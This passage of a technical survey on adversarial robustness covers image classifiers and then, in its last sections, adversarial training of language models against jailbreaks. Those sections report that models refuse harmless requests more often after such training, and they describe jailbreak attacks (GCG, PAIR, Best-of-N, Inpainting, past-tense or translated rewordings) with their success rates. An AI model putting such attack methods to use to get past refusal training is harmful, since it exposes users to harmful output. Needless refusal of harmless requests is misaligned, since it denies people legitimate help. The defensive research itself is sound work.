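The later steps are harder to attribute. Going from 1 million to 20 million images added 3.4 points, but training was also three times as long. The next step changed both the number of images and the size of the network. These changes tend to go together because a network can train for longer on a larger collection before it starts to overfit.

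The diffusion model that produces the synthetic images is trained on the same 50,000 photographs, so the images contain no information about the population beyond what those photographs and the generator's design provide. The self-training theorems in the previous section don't explain this gain, because they assume new inputs from the true distribution. Copies of the training photographs would be no more useful than the originals, so the diffusion model probably learns regularities in the photographs that adversarial training alone does not pick up.

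Huang and colleagues tested this idea using the diffusion model's internal representations directly. During adversarial training, they also trained the classifier to represent a perturbed image similarly to how the diffusion model represents the original image with a little noise added. Without synthetic images, this raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 50 million synthetic images, it raised the vision transformer's accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%.

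The control experiment replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. With a million synthetic images, robust accuracy was 62.62% using this network's representations, 64.09% using the diffusion model's, and 63.35% with no alignment. The benefit therefore depended on learning to generate images, not just on training with noisy ones.

Synthetic images also help on ImageNet. Four million of them raised the ConvNeXt-B network's robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255 from 49.40% to 54.34%, and aligning the network's representations raised it to 56.42%.

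### Current scores on CIFAR-10

The vision transformer with 72.03% robust accuracy has an empirical adversarial risk of about 28% on the test images, counting only the errors AutoAttack finds. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 networks that RobustBench listed for the same radius, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust, a WRN-94-16 with the MeanSparse operation, kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The average for all 98 was 53.44%.

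The lead of about three points may be smaller than it looks. AutoAttack overstated the robust accuracy of another network with MeanSparse by about 2.5 points, and each score also has a margin of error of about a point because the test set is finite.

Robust networks still make more errors than ordinary networks on clean images. The WRN-94-16 classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network in the survey. Bunzel found that robust networks were on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary network and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

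*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites scaling experiments in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with network size and the amount of data but levels off near 90%. This limit must be an extrapolation, since the best networks score well below it. The limit exists partly because some perturbed images also fool people, which makes the fixed label wrong for those images even at 8/255.

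Accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. For a small adversarially trained network, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, the last of which is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Conflicts between training images of different classes begin only at about 27/255, so they can't explain the low accuracy at 16/255.

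### When an exact fit does no harm

A network can fit its training set almost perfectly under attack and still be robust on new inputs, which is called *benign overfitting*. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can occur in a simplified vision transformer whose single attention layer learns how much weight to give each patch of an image.

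In their model, one patch of each image contains a signal, a vector of length ‖μ‖ whose direction depends on the label. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The adversary may move every patch by a Euclidean distance of at most τ. If the signal is strong enough and τ is small enough compared with ‖μ‖, adversarial training brings the training loss close to zero, and with high probability

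population adversarial risk ≤ exp( −C (‖μ‖/σ)² (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² ),

where C is a constant. The bound on the clean risk is the same without the last factor. For example, if the clean bound is 10⁻⁸ and the adversary can move each patch by half the length of the signal, the exponent shrinks to a quarter and the adversarial bound is 10⁻².

When τ is small, the attention layer learns to give more weight to the signal patch, much as it would without an adversary. When τ is closer to ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel the updates that would increase this weight, and the network continues to weight all patches about equally. It then behaves like a linear classifier and needs a stronger signal or more examples. The bound still holds, but only up to a radius proportional to ‖μ‖.

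CIFAR-10 is far from meeting these conditions. The theorem requires d to be at least on the order of n², which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 training images, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. It also requires n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) to be at least a constant. Together, these conditions require the signal's length to be at least on the order of √n noise standard deviations, or more than 200 for a sample of that size. The theorem shows that a perfect fit can be harmless, but it doesn't predict results on photographs.

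### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

Every training image in Zhang and colleagues' model contains a signal that the network can learn. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) study the case where a few images contain no learnable signal.

To find such images in CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each design, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They tested every network at the point in training where it was most robust. If all 60 networks failed on a training image, they called it *robustly unlearnable* for that design. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WRN-28-10 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10.

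They then analyzed a two-layer network on artificial data. Most training images contain a signal u, and a few contain a different signal v, to which the network's weights cannot respond. Training proceeds in three stages:

1. The network learns u. Once it classifies the images with u confidently, they have little further effect on its weights.
2. The images with v still have a high loss. The network can reduce it only by memorizing the noise in those particular images.
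3. On a new image, the adversary adds a pattern that matches the memorized noise and outweighs the signal u.

In this model, the adversarial risk on new images with u approaches zero as the dimension grows if the training set contains no v images. A few v images can raise that risk to at least close to 1/2, even when the network has already learned the right signal. The number of v images needed can stay constant however large the training set is.

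In this model, the adversary can change only the patch with the signal during training, but it can change every coordinate at test time. The training attack therefore never exploits the memorized noise. In real adversarial training, the attack could exploit this noise, which might discourage memorization. Some of the predicted gap may therefore come from the weaker training attack rather than the finite sample. The theorem also requires d to be at least on the order of n².

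The paper's main subject is *adversarial distillation*, in which a network (the student) learns from the probabilities that another robust network (the teacher) assigns to each class, instead of from the labels alone. If the teacher is confident about the v images, the student memorizes their noise, just as it would with ordinary labels. If the teacher considers both classes equally likely, nothing consistently pushes the student to memorize the noise, and its adversarial risk stays low for longer than a student with a confident teacher takes to memorize it.

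Lee and Chung compared two teachers on CIFAR-10, using five distillation methods with each. They measured a teacher's uncertainty by its entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and about 2.3 when all ten classes are equally likely. On the unlearnable images, the average entropy was 0.059 for one teacher and 1.882 for the other. The students had these average results:

| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
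|---|---|---|
| Final robust generalization gap | 53.2 points | 28.1 points |
| Fall in robust test accuracy from its peak | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Final robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Final clean accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |

The uncertain teacher almost eliminated robust overfitting, but a gap of 28 points remained. If the training and test figures use the same attack, the confident teacher's students reached about 96% robust accuracy on the training images, and the uncertain teacher's students reached about 83%. Much of the reduction in the gap therefore came from fitting the training images less closely.

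### Experiments that separate the explanations

The comparison between teachers is weak evidence by itself, because the two teachers also differ in design and training. Lee and Chung ran a more informative second experiment, in which they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 training sets where unlearnable images replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images increased, robust test accuracy fell and the gap grew, both under ordinary adversarial training and with a confident teacher. With an uncertain teacher, test accuracy remained stable even at 20%.

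The replacement also removed up to a fifth of the learnable images, which could have lowered accuracy by itself. But the students of the uncertain teacher were trained without the same images and did not get noticeably worse. The harm therefore depended on how the networks were made to fit the unlearnable images.

This experiment also reconciles the two theories. Both predict low adversarial risk when every training image contains a signal the network can use. They differ in whether the training set includes images without such a signal. CIFAR-10 apparently includes such images for all four network designs.

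Wrong labels are another possible cause, since the lower bound by More and colleagues shows that fitting noisy labels creates a gap. But the number of unlearnable images fell from 8,979 to 1,559 with larger networks, and we would expect it to stay about the same if the images were simply mislabelled. This isn't conclusive, since a larger network may memorize more wrong labels before it reaches its peak, and some of the last 1,559 images may well have wrong labels.

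The results with synthetic images suggest that low robust accuracy is not simply due to too little information in the training sample. A lower bound like the one Schmidt and colleagues proved for Gaussian classes applies to every learner with the same sample. Generating more images from the 50,000 photographs raised robust accuracy to 72%, which would have been impossible if the photographs contained too little information to exceed 55%. The sample may still prevent robust accuracy from rising above some higher level.

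Synthetic images might help partly because they reduce the share of unlearnable images in the training data. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that synthetic images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real photographs, and suggest that image quality may not be the main reason synthetic images help. Counting the unlearnable images in a synthetic collection would test this explanation.

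Xiao and colleagues' explanation based on large weights is compatible with memorization. A network may need large weights to memorize the noise in individual images, so large weights and memorization could be parts of the same process.

### The same risks in language models

Language models present a similar problem. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that make them comply. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) define an empirical and a population adversarial risk for this setting. Each example pairs a prompt with a harmful response, and the loss is high if the model gives that response instead of refusing. The adversary perturbs the prompt's *embeddings*, the vectors that represent its words inside the model.

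They attribute the remaining vulnerability to two errors:

- **Poor coverage of the distribution:** the training prompts leave out many ways of making a request. A model may refuse one wording but comply when the request is in another language or in the past tense.
- **Poor search inside the ball:** the attack used in training misses the worst perturbation of a prompt.

Earlier methods mostly improved the search. One of them, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the embeddings of a fixed set of prompts. Hu and colleagues' *distributional adversarial training* (DAT) applies the same kind of perturbation to a broader set. For each of 100 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark, they had a diffusion language model generate 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective against the model they wanted to protect.

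They tested the trained models on 100 behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, with five attacks named GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, Direct and Inpainting. The "best of all" figure counts a behaviour as broken if any of the five succeeds. For Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the success rates were:

| Training | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 98% | 100% |
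| Perturbed embeddings only (CAT) | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both (DAT) | 0% | 32% | 36% |

MixAT, which combines several kinds of attack during training, had a best-of-all rate of 77%. On a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, the best-of-all rate was 93% for CAT, 75% for MixAT and 18% for DAT.

The two middle rows of the table support the distinction between the two errors. Training only with perturbed embeddings stopped the Best-of-N attack but hardly affected the Inpainting attack, while training only with generated prompts did roughly the reverse.

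Training on more generated prompts also lowered the success rate of Inpainting, from 54% with 1 prompt per behaviour to 22% with 16. The effectiveness of the prompts mattered too. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 *least* effective of the 1,000 generated prompts, Inpainting succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt.

The 22% figure is lower than the 32% in the main comparison, although both used 16 prompts per behaviour. The models in the test that varied the number of prompts complied with about 40% of harmless requests, compared with 46% in the main comparison, which may explain some of the difference.

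Hu and colleagues also bound the error from replacing the true distribution of prompts with the generator's. For a given harmful response, the *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of prompts. Let κ be the average of this distance over harmful responses. If the adversarial loss always lies between −M and M, the population risks under the two distributions differ by at most 2Mκ. With M = 1 and κ = 0.1, for example, the difference is at most 0.2.

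The bound assumes a small κ, which is hard to check for natural language. It also compares the risks over two complete distributions, but training uses only 16 selected prompts per behaviour. The bound doesn't account for the error from using so few prompts, or for the change in distribution from choosing the most effective ones.

### How much of the language-model gap is sampling error

The experiments don't measure the robust generalization gap directly. That would require running the same attacks on the training behaviours and on new behaviours from the same source. Because the training prompts came from HarmBench and the test behaviours from JailbreakBench, the 88% success rate against CAT combines finite-sample error with the effect of any difference between the two benchmarks. Holding out some HarmBench behaviours for testing would separate these two effects.

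The strongest test attack also favours DAT. Inpainting uses the same generation method as the DAT training prompts, so the test behaviours were new to the model but the style of the prompts was not. We can bound the best-of-all rate without Inpainting from the results for the other four attacks. It is at least the highest of their success rates and at most their sum:

| | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
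|---|---|---|
| CAT | 13–17% | 14–34% |
| MixAT | 4–10% | 5–7% |
| DAT | 8–18% | 5–8% |

Without Inpainting, DAT is clearly better than CAT on Qwen2.5-14B but has no clear advantage on Llama3-8B, and MixAT does about as well as DAT or better on both models. The main comparison does not include past-tense or translated requests, which Hu and colleagues use as examples to motivate the method. They have released their code and models, so other researchers can run those tests.

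Sampling error in the test is a smaller concern. If the 100 behaviours are an iid sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 13.6 points for each rate. The 41-point difference between MixAT and DAT on Llama3-8B is much larger.

A more basic problem is that Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity and limited the training attack only by its number of steps, which was 20 for Llama3-8B. With no limit on distance, a perfect search could turn any prompt into any other sequence of embeddings of the same length. The worst loss would then depend on the harmful response and the prompt's length but not its wording, so one prompt of each length would be enough for each behaviour.

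The additional prompts did help, which suggests that the 20-step search depended heavily on where it started. The generated prompts gave it more starting points, so what Hu and colleagues describe as better coverage of the distribution could equally be described as a better search. The two errors would be distinct only if the radius were finite.

The additional training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a test of harmless requests that can look harmful, Llama3-8B complied with 66% before the training and 46% after either CAT or DAT. For Qwen2.5-14B, compliance fell from 75% to 54% with CAT and to 46% with DAT. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so success rates are comparable only between models that are about equally willing to answer harmless requests. When Hu and colleagues varied the training settings on Llama3-8B, DAT resisted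 Inpainting better than CAT and MixAT at similar levels of compliance.
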